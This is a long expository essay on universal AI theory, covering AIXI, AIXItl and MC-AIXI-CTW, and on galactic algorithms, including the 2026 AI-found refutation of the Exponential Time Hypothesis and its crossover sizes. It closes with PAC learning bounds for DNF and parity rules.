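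Solomonoff's predictions are uncomputable too, but they are limit computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to the right values. AIXI's policy, as Hutter originally defined it for an infinite lifetime, is not even limit computable for some universal machines.

Ties are one reason. In the lever example with two pulls left, the estimated values of A and B converge to the same number, but which estimate is higher may keep alternating forever, so the recommended action may never settle. Accepting any policy whose value is within some small ε of the best solves this, because an agent that changes its choice only for a clear improvement eventually stops changing it.

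The other reason is that some programs in the mixture stop producing percepts, as if the world had ended. The original definition counts rewards only in futures that go on forever, so an agent built on it prefers a reward of 0.001 followed by endless zeros to a reward of 1 followed by the end of the world. No finite amount of checking can confirm that a future never ends, so on some machines even a near-optimal version of this agent is not limit computable. Leike and Hutter instead count each reward when it arrives. With this change and the tolerance ε, they obtain a limit-computable agent, though there is still no bound on how long one has to wait for a good action.

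### AIXItl and the search for provably honest programs

Hutter's remedy was AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. These programs are complete agents, since a good agent may contain shortcuts that make a full search of the tree of futures unnecessary. Putting the same limits on the environments in the mixture would achieve little, because the agent would still have to do that search. Hutter notes that a brute-force chess player with a reasonable time limit plays very badly.

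To choose among them, AIXItl needs a way to compare their advice. Each candidate program outputs an action together with an estimate of the total reward it expects to earn. Nothing stops a bad program from printing an enormous estimate, so AIXItl admits only programs with a proof that their estimates never exceed their true expected reward under ξ. Such proofs exist even though the true value is uncomputable, because a program can approximate the optimal value from below and stop at any point. The procedure is as follows:

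1. Write out every string of P bits and check whether it is a proof that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs that pass and are at most l bits long.
2. At each decision, run every remaining program for up to t steps. If a program has not finished by then, set its estimate to zero.
3. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate, receive the next percept, and return to step 2.

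Hutter proves that, judged by the estimates agents can justify, the resulting agent is at least as good as every agent within the limits that has a proof of at most P bits. Each decision takes about t × 2^l steps, or about 10³⁰⁷ for l = 1,000 bits and t = 10⁶. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need roughly 3 × 10²⁸¹ years to compute the first move.

The proof search comes before that and takes on the order of P² × 2^P steps. A proof about a program is usually much longer than the program, so P might be 10,000, which gives about 10³⁰¹⁸ steps. The agent runs this search only once, so an analysis of its long-run speed can leave the search out.

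Even with faster hardware, the guarantee would still have a gap, because a program that performs very well but cannot prove a high estimate of its reward loses to a mediocre program that can. Hutter thought that, above some level of complexity, good decisions would always come with some kind of justification, but he conceded that this justification might be hard to turn into a provable estimate of reward.

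### MC-AIXI-CTW, a version that ran

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built the first version of AIXI that a computer could run. They replaced the mixture of all programs with context tree weighting, extended so that its predictions depend on the agent's actions as well as on past percepts. In their experiments, the model used only the most recent bits, up to a limit of 32 to 96 depending on the game.

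For planning, they replaced AIXI's sums and maxima with Monte Carlo tree search. The agent sampled possible futures from its model, kept an average score for each action it tried, and took more samples of actions that looked promising. It looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead, so information that would become useful later had no value to it. This removed most of the exploration that AIXI's formula produces by itself, and they added random actions to compensate.

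They tested the agent on nine small games without telling it the rules. In Tiger, for example, one door hides gold worth 10 points and another hides a tiger worth −100. The agent can give up a point to listen for the tiger, which gives the right answer 85% of the time. The table lists what the agent needed for optimal or nearly optimal play on a workstation of the time.

| Game | Steps of experience | Simulated futures per decision | Seconds per decision |
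|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |

In the rock-paper-scissors game, the opponent repeats rock whenever it has just won with rock, and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock and then to play paper, which earns an average of ¼ point a round. Kuhn poker uses a deck of three cards, and against a perfect opponent the second player can earn at most 1/18 of a chip per round. The agent took five million steps to learn to earn that much. The ninth game was a version of Pacman in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings.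 Nobody knows the best strategy for it. The agent did at least as well as two earlier learning methods, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on the games where Veness and colleagues compared them.

These results showed that the theory could suggest a working design, but they did not lead to a method that scales. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, write that practical algorithms of that kind remain elusive and that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

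More recent work tries to avoid the tree search. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define an agent that directly predicts the total reward that will follow each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, except in a small fraction τ of cases, when it acts at random. They prove that its expected reward eventually stays within ε of the best achievable from its situation at the time. But the general version mixes over a universal class of predictors and is as uncomputable as AIXI. The proof also multiplies the prediction error by the number of actions divided by τ, once for each step ahead. With four actions, τ = 0.01 and ten steps, the combined factor is about 10²⁶, so the bound is informative only when the predictions are almost perfect.

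### Priors that experience cannot correct

Some of AIXI's defects would remain even with unlimited computation. Changing the universal machine adds at most a constant to the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no similar bound holds for AIXI.

They take any computable policy π, such as doing nothing, and any universal mixture ξ. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but pays 0 forever after the first deviation. The new mixture is

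ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

This is still a universal mixture, because every program keeps a positive weight. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no evidence can change their relative weights. For ε = 0.01, the agent gives ν a probability of about 99%. It therefore expects a value of at most 0.0099 from any deviation, out of a maximum of 1. It will stick to π as long as it expects a value above 0.01 from doing so.

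The universal machine behind ξ′ can look harmless, because it needs a translator of only about seven bits to run programs written for the original machine. In pure prediction, this difference would add about the same amount to the total loss, but here it determines the agent's behaviour. In a task that rewards correct predictions of bits, for example, an AIXI with the matching prior will forever follow a policy that gets one bit in three right and earns ⅓ per step, although tossing a coin would earn ½.

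The same construction undermines the Legg–Hutter score, because with a suitable choice of machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property. Whenever another policy acts differently, some computable environment rewards the original policy's action and punishes the other's.

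Such priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural, but nobody has found an accepted definition of a natural machine. Requiring a short translator would not rule out a machine whose translator is only seven bits long. Forced exploration is a more direct remedy. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp performs optimally on average in the long run, whatever the machine, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a limit-computable agent based on it. To reach optimal performance, BayesExp has to try actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. The optimality criterion also compares an agent only with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent that has walked into an inescapable trap counts as optimal there.

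### Agents that cannot model their equals

AIXI's mixture contains only computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI is outside the class that the first one considers, and the learning guarantee does not apply. Adding such worlds to the class does not directly solve the problem, because the optimal agent for the larger class may fall outside that class too. Game theorists call this the grain-of-truth problem. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if each gives some positive probability, a grain of truth, to what the others actually do. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

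Benya Fallenstein and colleagues found a way around this problem in 2015 with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. Given a program and a probability p, it answers yes if the program outputs 1 with probability above p and no if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. This randomness blocks the diagonal argument. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability above ½, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always answered yes, or always answered no, would be wrong. But if it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

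Kim and Lee use such an oracle to give their agent a grain of truth. Their agent considers every predictor that a program with access to the oracle can estimate. Such a program can then also estimate the agent's own policy and the rewards it leads to, so the correct predictor is in the class. They also prove that several such agents in one environment eventually play nearly best responses to one another.

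*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier uses of reflective oracles, including 2025 work by Cole Wyeth and colleagues. Its agent's hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent itself, so the agent predicts its own actions along with its percepts. The prior covers all computable universes and favours simple ones, and the paper proves that this class contains the universe the agents actually inhabit.

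Such an agent also treats its own choices as evidence about others. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so the prior makes similarity likely. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the agent expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. Standard game theory recommends defection because it treats the two choices as independent.

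These constructions show that agents can hold consistent beliefs about one another without an infinite regress, so mutual prediction, which had been impossible, is now possible in principle. The beliefs are no easier to compute, though, and nobody can build such agents because no program can act as a reflective oracle.

### AIXI as the end of a scale of intelligence

Genewein and colleagues put AIXI, which has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, at the top of a scale, as an endpoint that increasingly powerful systems can approach. They define artificial general intelligence as a system at about the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as one that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts in virtually every field. They list several of the problems above as shortcomings of the theory, and add that average performance over all computable worlds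 may not be the right measure for AI meant to be useful in ours.

The endpoint gives an upper bound. For instance, no system can learn from less data on average under the universal prior. But we may learn little about systems with limits from an endpoint that no system can reach. Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal agent must at least be limit computable, since otherwise it would be "useless to guide practical research". Their near-optimal version of AIXI meets this requirement, but the requirement sets no limit on how long the computation can take.

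An agent can also score close to AIXI without being anything we would normally call intelligent. Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, and the agent in their proof is a lookup table of AIXI's first k actions. If each reward counts 1% less than the one before and there are only two possible percepts, a table covering 459 steps comes within 0.01 of AIXI's score and has about 10¹³⁸ entries. A short program that made the same choices would get the same score as the table, because the score doesn't account for memory or computing time.

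Anyone choosing between two designs that fit on the same computer mainly needs to know how much computation each one requires, which AIXI leaves out. Genewein and colleagues use trends in hardware, investment and algorithmic efficiency to estimate how fast AI might improve, and they don't use AIXI in the calculation.

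## Guarantees that hold only for enormous inputs

The analysis of AIXItl counts computing time but leaves out the 10³⁰¹⁸ steps of the proof search because they happen only once. Some well-known results about algorithms have the same weakness, because they account for computation only up to a hidden constant or only for inputs larger than anyone could write down.

### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a single method for solving every problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as factoring a number or filling in a sudoku. The user supplies a program that checks proposed answers. Levin's search then runs all possible programs side by side and uses the checker on whatever they print.

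Shorter programs get more time. In phase i, every program p of length |p| up to i gets 2^(i−|p|) steps, the same schedule that Schmidhuber later used for the speed prior. As in Solomonoff's mixture, the weights 2^−|p| sum to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2ⁱ steps and all the phases up to that point take fewer than 2ⁱ⁺¹. Suppose that p prints a correct answer after t steps, including the check. It finishes in the first phase that gives it at least t steps, and in that phase 2ⁱ is less than 2 × 2^|p| × t. Apart from the cost of switching between programs, the whole search takes fewer than

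4 × 2^|p| × t

steps. This holds for every program p that solves the problem, including the fastest one, which nobody needs to know. The factor in front of t does not depend on the input, so if some program takes O(n³) steps, so does Levin's search.

For a 100-bit program, 2^|p| is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If that program needs a million steps, the bound for Levin's search is about 5 × 10³⁶ steps, or 160 billion years at 10¹⁸ steps a second. For a 1,000-bit program (only about 125 typed characters) that also needs a million steps, the factor is about 10³⁰¹ and the time is about 10²⁸² years.

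If P = NP, Levin's search already finds solutions to NP problems in polynomial time whenever solutions exist. A proof that P = NP would therefore not have to supply a new algorithm, because Levin's was published half a century ago.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin's factor multiplies the running time. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002), Marcus Hutter moved nearly all of it into a cost that the user pays once per run. The method also works for problems whose answers are hard to check. The user specifies a function, for example with a slow program that computes it, and three processes run in parallel:

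1. The first gets a tenth of the computing time. It goes through all possible proofs, looking for a proof that some program p computes the specified function and takes at most t_p(x) steps on input x.
2. The second, with another tenth, calculates these time limits for the actual input and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
3. The third gets the remaining 80% and runs the current leader, starting again with a doubled allowance whenever the time runs out, so that it can switch to a better program.

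For every program p with such a proof, the total time is at most

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p.

The restarts multiply the running time by at most 4, and 4 divided by 0.8 is 5. The middle term is usually small for large inputs, because limits such as n³ are quick to calculate. The constant c_p covers the search through all shorter proofs and grows roughly as 2 to the power of the proof's length. For a proof of 10,000 bits, it exceeds 10³⁰¹⁰ steps.

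Matrix multiplication shows how little the guarantee helps in practice. The school method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n × n matrices. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results found with AI. According to *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026), they include a method that takes about n^2.25 steps, with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Because a proof exists, Hutter's algorithm multiplies matrices within a factor of 5 of that speed, plus the constants, and has done so since 2002, but nobody could have learned the faster method by running it.

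Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan coined the name "galactic algorithm" for a method that is faster than the alternatives only on inputs too large ever to occur. This can happen because the method has a huge constant factor or because it improves the growth rate only slightly. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists new methods from the same release for the Fourier transform and for multiplying whole numbers. They reduce the running time from n log n to roughly n (log n)^0.9999999999999. For n = 10⁸⁰, about the number of atoms in the observable universe, the saving is less than one part in a trillion.

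### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The most discussed galactic algorithm of that month solves 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause requires at least one of up to three conditions to hold, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". 3-SAT is NP-hard, and a proposed assignment is easy to check.

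Trying every assignment of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. A 1985 algorithm by Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer takes about 1.618ⁿ (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). In 1998 four researchers analysed a simpler procedure, PPSZ. It visits the variables in random order, inferring each value from the clauses if it can and tossing a coin otherwise. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* traces the later improvements, which lowered the base from about 1.308 to 1.307032 by July 2026. For 100 variables, 1.307ⁿ is about 4 × 10¹¹, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

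Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that such improvements must stop at some base above 1. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. The record of 1.307ⁿ equals 2^(0.386n), so it implied only that c was at most about 0.386.

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had found a proof that the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed the next day. According to its provenance statement, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, after writing 14 million tokens without human input. Both companies formalised their results in Lean, though OpenAI's formal version proves a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who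 used ChatGPT extensively, posted an 18-page elementary proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

The bound in both companies' papers is

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The square root of log n eventually outgrows any multiple of log log n. For every c > 0, the exponent therefore falls below cn once n is large enough, which contradicts the hypothesis. By the same reasoning as for matrices, Hutter's algorithm, which dates from 2002, also solves 3-SAT in subexponential time.

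### Counting by extrapolation

Both algorithms count satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the main idea of OpenAI's paper without advanced mathematics.

If 100 variables fall into two groups of 50 and no clause contains variables from both, a program can count the solutions for each group separately and multiply the two counts. That takes 2 × 2⁵⁰ trials instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas do not split this way, because their clauses connect all the variables to one another.

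OpenAI's algorithm therefore embeds the formula in a family of altered formulas, controlled by a number T. At T = 0 the formula is the original one, and at certain other values it almost splits into separate groups. A generalised version of the count is a polynomial in T, so a program can calculate it at those values and extrapolate to T = 0.

Dias and Lima's example has three variables and two clauses, "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃". It has five solutions: four with x₂ true, and one with x₂ false and the other two true. Suppose we replace x₂ in the second clause with the blend (1 − T)x₂ + T x₃, where 1 means true and 0 means false. At T = 1 the second clause becomes "x₃ or x₃", which shares no variables with the first. The first clause has three solutions and the second has one, so the count is 3 × 1 = 3. The generalised count is linear in T with a slope of −2, so the count at T = 0 is 3 + 2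 = 5.

Real formulas cannot split completely. Each group has to pass on a few summaries, such as how many of its variables are true, and the program must go through every combination of these summaries. It also needs slopes and higher derivatives at the points where the formula splits, and these are expensive to calculate. The technical achievement is to keep all these costs down together while the groups shrink as a fraction of the whole. Up to a constant, the number of groups is √log n / (log log n)². For 10⁸⁰ variables, with natural logarithms, that expression is about ½, so there is nothing to split. (An appendix to OpenAI's paper reaches the slightly better bound above by another method.)

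### Where the new algorithms start to win

Suppose the hidden constant in the new bound were 1 and the logarithms were in base 2. At a million variables, the exponent would be about 0.97n, far worse than the record's 0.386n. The new bound is smaller only when log₂ log₂ n / √log₂ n falls below 0.386, which happens when log₂ n reaches about 558, or n about 10¹⁶⁸. A hidden constant of 2 would raise the crossover to about 10¹¹⁴⁰.

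The real constants are much larger. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates the input size at which the leading term of Anthropic's bound drops below the bounds of the best earlier methods, then improves the algorithm to lower that size. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider) calculates how large the input must be before OpenAI's algorithms do anything other than exhaustive search.

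| Algorithm | Compared with | Size the input must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| The bound with a hidden constant of 1 | 1.307ⁿ | 10¹⁶⁸ variables |
| The bound with a hidden constant of 2 | 1.307ⁿ | 10¹¹⁴⁰ variables |
| Anthropic's, with one clause per variable | exhaustive search | about 10²⁴⁰⁰ clauses |
| Anthropic's, with one clause per variable | best earlier methods | about 10¹⁰¹⁹² clauses |
| The same after Majdoddin's improvements | best earlier methods | about 10¹²⁶ clauses |
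| Anthropic's, for any 3-SAT formula | best earlier methods | 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables |
| OpenAI's, from the appendix | exhaustive search | at least 10³⁹⁴⁵⁶ variables and clauses |
| OpenAI's, from the main text | exhaustive search | at least 2^(10¹⁰) variables |

The number 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) has more than 600 billion digits. The thresholds for Anthropic's algorithm are optimistic, because they leave out the smaller terms of the bound.

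A usable method would need a new idea, not just better engineering. Majdoddin proves that, as far as the leading term goes, no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can win on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, whatever its constants. Majdoddin also notes that both companies state in their papers that their algorithms are not meant to be run.

### What happened to the hardness results

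Researchers had used ETH to show that other problems are hard, by proving that if ETH holds, no algorithm can solve them faster than some bound. These theorems are still correct, but their premise is false, so they no longer give a reason to think the problems are hard. The same is true of results based on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), under which the base of the exponential in the best possible running time approaches 2 as clauses get longer. SETH implies ETH, so it is also false.

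Some of the conclusions are now false as well. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Vertex Cover and Independent Set among the problems that now have subexponential algorithms. In Independent Set, the goal is to find a large set of points in a network with no two of them linked. No subexponential algorithm is known for variants in which the chosen points must be connected to one another. The natural translation of connectedness into 3-SAT uses on the order of n log n variables. With that many variables, the new bound has an exponent of roughly n × √log n × log log n, which is larger than n.

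In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow explains that the Traveling Salesman problem, finding the shortest tour of n cities, gets no faster to solve for a similar reason. The best method still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps. Fortnow also cautions that a hypothesis's consequences can be true even if the hypothesis is false.

Much of the lost theory can be rebuilt on weaker assumptions. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It implies that for every ε > 0, 3-SAT has no algorithm that takes 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps. The new algorithms are consistent with it, since their exponent eventually exceeds n^0.99, or n to any other fixed power below 1. For the problem of finding a closed route through every point of a network drawn on a page without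 crossings, ETH ruled out an exponent that grows more slowly than √n, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out n^0.49. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) rebuilds other bounds on a different assumption, from the theory of problems whose difficulty depends on a parameter besides input size.

Results that show only that a problem is NP-hard, including many of the best-known hardness results about learning and games, still stand because they never relied on ETH. Other results became stronger, because OpenAI's October release also contained a Lean-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than a standard technique provides. For example, that technique can divide the points of a network into two groups so that the number of links between them is at least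 87.8% of the maximum. The claim that no fast method can guarantee a higher percentage used to depend on the conjecture and now depends only on P ≠ NP.

Two other assumptions failed that autumn. Bill Gasarch, in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), describes an Anthropic algorithm for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Researchers had believed the problem needs about n² steps, but the new method takes n^1.9992. Even if both methods had the same constant factors, the new one would be twice as fast as an n² method only for lists longer than 10³⁷⁶. The other new algorithm finds the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network in n^2.9995 steps instead of n³.

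The case for these assumptions, which Gasarch had set out two years earlier, was largely that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed. In the talk *On the Strong Exponential*, the complexity theorist Ryan Williams had said he believed SETH was false, and acknowledged that this was the minority view. A history of failed attempts turned out to be weak evidence about exact exponents. Such a history is also part of the case for P ≠ NP, so it should probably count for a little less there too. But a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would be a far larger step than any of these, and Fortnow writes that the October release brings us no closer to knowing whether one exists.

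None of this changes how hard the problems are at sizes people encounter. *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) concludes that the new algorithms probably do not make it significantly easier for ordinary computers to simulate quantum ones, and that the algorithms are unlikely to be practical.

### Recht's objection

Recht (2026) argues in *Galactus the Devourer* that complexity theorists have forgotten the problem their field set out to solve. In 1965 Jack Edmonds published a method for pairing off as many points of a network as possible, using only linked pairs. He wanted to call it efficient, but no definition of efficiency existed, so he proposed that a "good" algorithm is one whose running time stays below some well-behaved function of the input size, for inputs of every size. His method took on the order of n⁴ steps, while listing every possible pairing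 takes exponential time.

Edmonds also warned that a rigid criterion could hold back useful algorithms, but later theorists, including Richard Karp, made polynomial time the definition of "good". Recht objects that a method taking n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps meets this definition but is useless, and that thousands of papers have produced results "unmoored from the realities of computation". His main example is the refutation of ETH, because on any input that could exist, OpenAI's algorithm falls back on the exhaustive search that Edmonds wanted to avoid.

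Defenders of polynomial time usually argue that it has been a good guide for the problems people study. When researchers find a polynomial-time method for a natural problem, its exponent is usually small or soon becomes small. Edmonds's n⁴ steps would take about four months for 10,000 points at a billion steps a second. In 1980 Silvio Micali and Vijay Vazirani published a method that takes about √n steps per link. With 50,000 links, that is five million steps, which take a few thousandths of a second. Polynomial algorithms also benefit much more from faster machines. A thousandfold increase in speed lets an n³ method handle inputs ten times as large, while a 2ⁿ method gains only ten extra units.

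The history of linear programming, the task of maximising a sum under linear constraints, offers evidence both for and against relying on asymptotic guarantees. Engineers had long used the simplex method when Victor Klee and George Minty showed in 1972 that it takes exponential time on contrived inputs. The first polynomial-time method, which Leonid Khachiyan published in 1979, had the better guarantee but was slower in practice. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar found a polynomial-time method that was also fast in practice, and methods based on it now compete with simplex.

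Recht is right that nothing in the definition guarantees this agreement with practice. The agreement is a pattern in the problems people have studied, and it depends on small exponents and modest constants. It does not extend to the October algorithm, which does not run in polynomial time. The criticism is less fair to the theorem, because ETH was always a claim about how running time grows as inputs grow without limit, and the proof settles that claim. Theorists have not always minded the distance from practice. *NP-complete Problems and Physics* describes a 2019 event where Edmonds interrupted a talk by Michael Sipser to insist that what matters is how quickly people can solve problems in the real world. Sipser asked why a mathematician should care about the real world, and the audience roared its approval.

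Practical work on 3-SAT and related problems has mostly developed separately from the theory. Modern SAT solvers assign variables one at a time and follow the consequences. When they reach a contradiction, they work out which choices caused it and add a new clause that rules out that combination for the rest of the search. Engineers use these solvers to check chip designs and software, with formulas that can have more than a million variables. For a million variables, the record bound of 1.307ⁿ allows about 10¹¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ steps, yet a solver may finish in minutes because such formulas have a lot of structure that it can exploit. A random formula with about 4.26 clauses per variable has no such structure, and the same solvers can be unable to prove that one with a thousand variables has no solution. A bound that depends only on n is still far higher for the chip design than for the random formula.

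## Statistical learning theory, when enough data is not enough

Much of statistical learning theory is only about how many examples a learner needs before a rule that fits them is likely to fit new cases as well. It leaves out the number of computing steps, which the theorems about 3-SAT include, though without the constants. For many kinds of rule, a few thousand examples are enough, but nobody knows a feasible way to find a rule that fits them.

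### How many examples are enough

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is the standard framework. A learner sees m independent examples from an unknown distribution, each labeled yes or no by an unknown rule from a known class H. It then outputs a rule h of its own. The error of h is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same distribution. This error must be at most ε ("approximately correct") with probability at least 1 − δ ("probably").

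For a finite class, the number of examples needed follows from a short calculation. Call a rule bad if its error is above ε. A bad rule labels one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The class contains at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| e^(−εm). This is no more than δ when

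m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, any rule in H that fits them all is good enough, however the learner found it. The bound holds for every distribution and depends on the size of H only through its logarithm. Apart from the choice of units, ln |H| is the number of bits needed to identify one rule. It is also the regret of a mixture that weights every rule equally.

Suppose H contains every rule that a program of up to 1,000 bits can compute. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ such programs, so ln |H| is below 694. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, about 7,000 examples are enough. But there are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ programs to search, and a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 7 × 10²⁷⁵ years to run one step of every program.

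The calculation fails for infinite classes, such as all the straight lines that divide a plane into a "yes" side and a "no" side. Around 1970, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a replacement for ln |H|, now called the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can label the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they can't label any four points in all 16 ways, so their VC dimension is 3. A class is learnable from a finite number of examples, whatever the distribution, exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

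That theorem does not mention computing time, although the original definition of PAC learning did. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked which concepts a machine can learn in a "reasonable (polynomial) number of steps", and warned that computational complexity seemed to seriously limit what could be learned. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, still describes the field as the study of learning with efficient algorithms. Much of the statistical work based on VC dimension dropped the limit on time but still counted the examples needed.

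### Three-term rules and the freedom to answer in another form

A 3-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) is a rule such as "fever and cough, or rash and no vaccination, or fever and recent travel". Each term lists conditions that must all hold, and the label is yes if at least one term is satisfied. A term can require a feature, require its absence or ignore it, so there are at most 27ⁿ such rules over n features. With 100 features and the same ε and δ, about 3,300 examples are enough.

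Finding a rule that fits them is another matter. Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant proved in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988) that the task is NP-hard for a learner that must itself output a 3-term DNF. Learning with such a restriction on the output is called proper learning. The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of coloring the points of a network with three colors so that no two linked points match. Each point gets its own feature, and the examples are as follows:

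- For each point i, an example with the label "yes" in which every feature is true except i.
- For each link between points i and j, an example with the label "no" in which every feature is true except i and j.

If a coloring exists, a 3-term DNF fits these examples. Its red term requires the feature of every point that is not red, and the other two terms are built the same way. The example for a red point satisfies the red term, because its only false feature is one that the term ignores. The example for a link satisfies no term, because the link's endpoints have different colors and every term therefore requires at least one of their two features, both of which are false in the example.

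Conversely, any 3-term DNF that fits the examples gives a coloring if each point takes the color of a term that its example satisfies. Suppose two linked points i and j shared a term. That term could not require i or j to be true, and it could not require any feature to be false, since no feature is false in both points' examples. The example for the link would then satisfy the term, which contradicts its "no" label. A fast learner with ε set below one over the number of examples would have to fit them all, and so would solve the coloring problem.

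The difficulty disappears in improper learning, where the learner may answer in a different form. The formula "(a and b) or (c and d) or (e and f)" is equivalent to a list of clauses, "a or c or e", "a or c or f" and so on, that must all hold. This list is a 3-CNF, the same kind of formula as in 3-SAT. To learn one, the learner starts with every possible clause of up to three conditions and deletes each clause that some "yes" example violates. With 100 features there are about 1.3 million clauses. There are many more 3-CNFs than 3-term DNFs, so the sample bound rises from about 3,300 examples to about 9 million. At a billion clause checks a second, the procedure takes a little over three hours.

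So the problem was hard because of the required form of the answer, and an easier form required more data. This doesn't help someone who needs a short rule that a doctor can read, because the output may contain thousands of clauses.

Pitt and Valiant's theorem needs only the assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithm, even a randomized one. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 did not affect that assumption, and a theorem proved the following month gives it mild support. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that Anthropic and then OpenAI proved Valiant's conjecture VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that theorists have treated as a warm-up since the late 1970s. The theorem shows that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant.

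### Parity, with and without noise

A parity rule uses a secret set of features and gives the label 1 when an odd number of them are 1. With 1,000 features there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ parity rules, almost as many as there were programs in the earlier example, and again about 7,000 examples are enough. This time the search is easy. Each example gives a linear equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds a rule that fits all the examples. This takes a few billion steps, which a computer can do in a few seconds.

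If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, Gaussian elimination fails because it adds equations together and the errors accumulate. The sum of ten such equations is wrong about 45% of the time and the sum of thirty about 49.9% of the time, which is hardly better than a coin toss. Picking 1,000 examples and hoping that all their labels are right fails too, since the chance of that is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. With somewhat more than 2,000 examples, the true rule will almost certainly fit better than any other, but nobody knows how to find it in reasonable time.

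The best general method, which Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published in 2000, takes 2^O(n/log n) steps and needs a similar number of examples. Special cases are easier. If only five of 1,000 features matter, a program can try all 8 × 10¹² combinations of five. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-Noise* (2025) describes faster methods that work when few labels are wrong.

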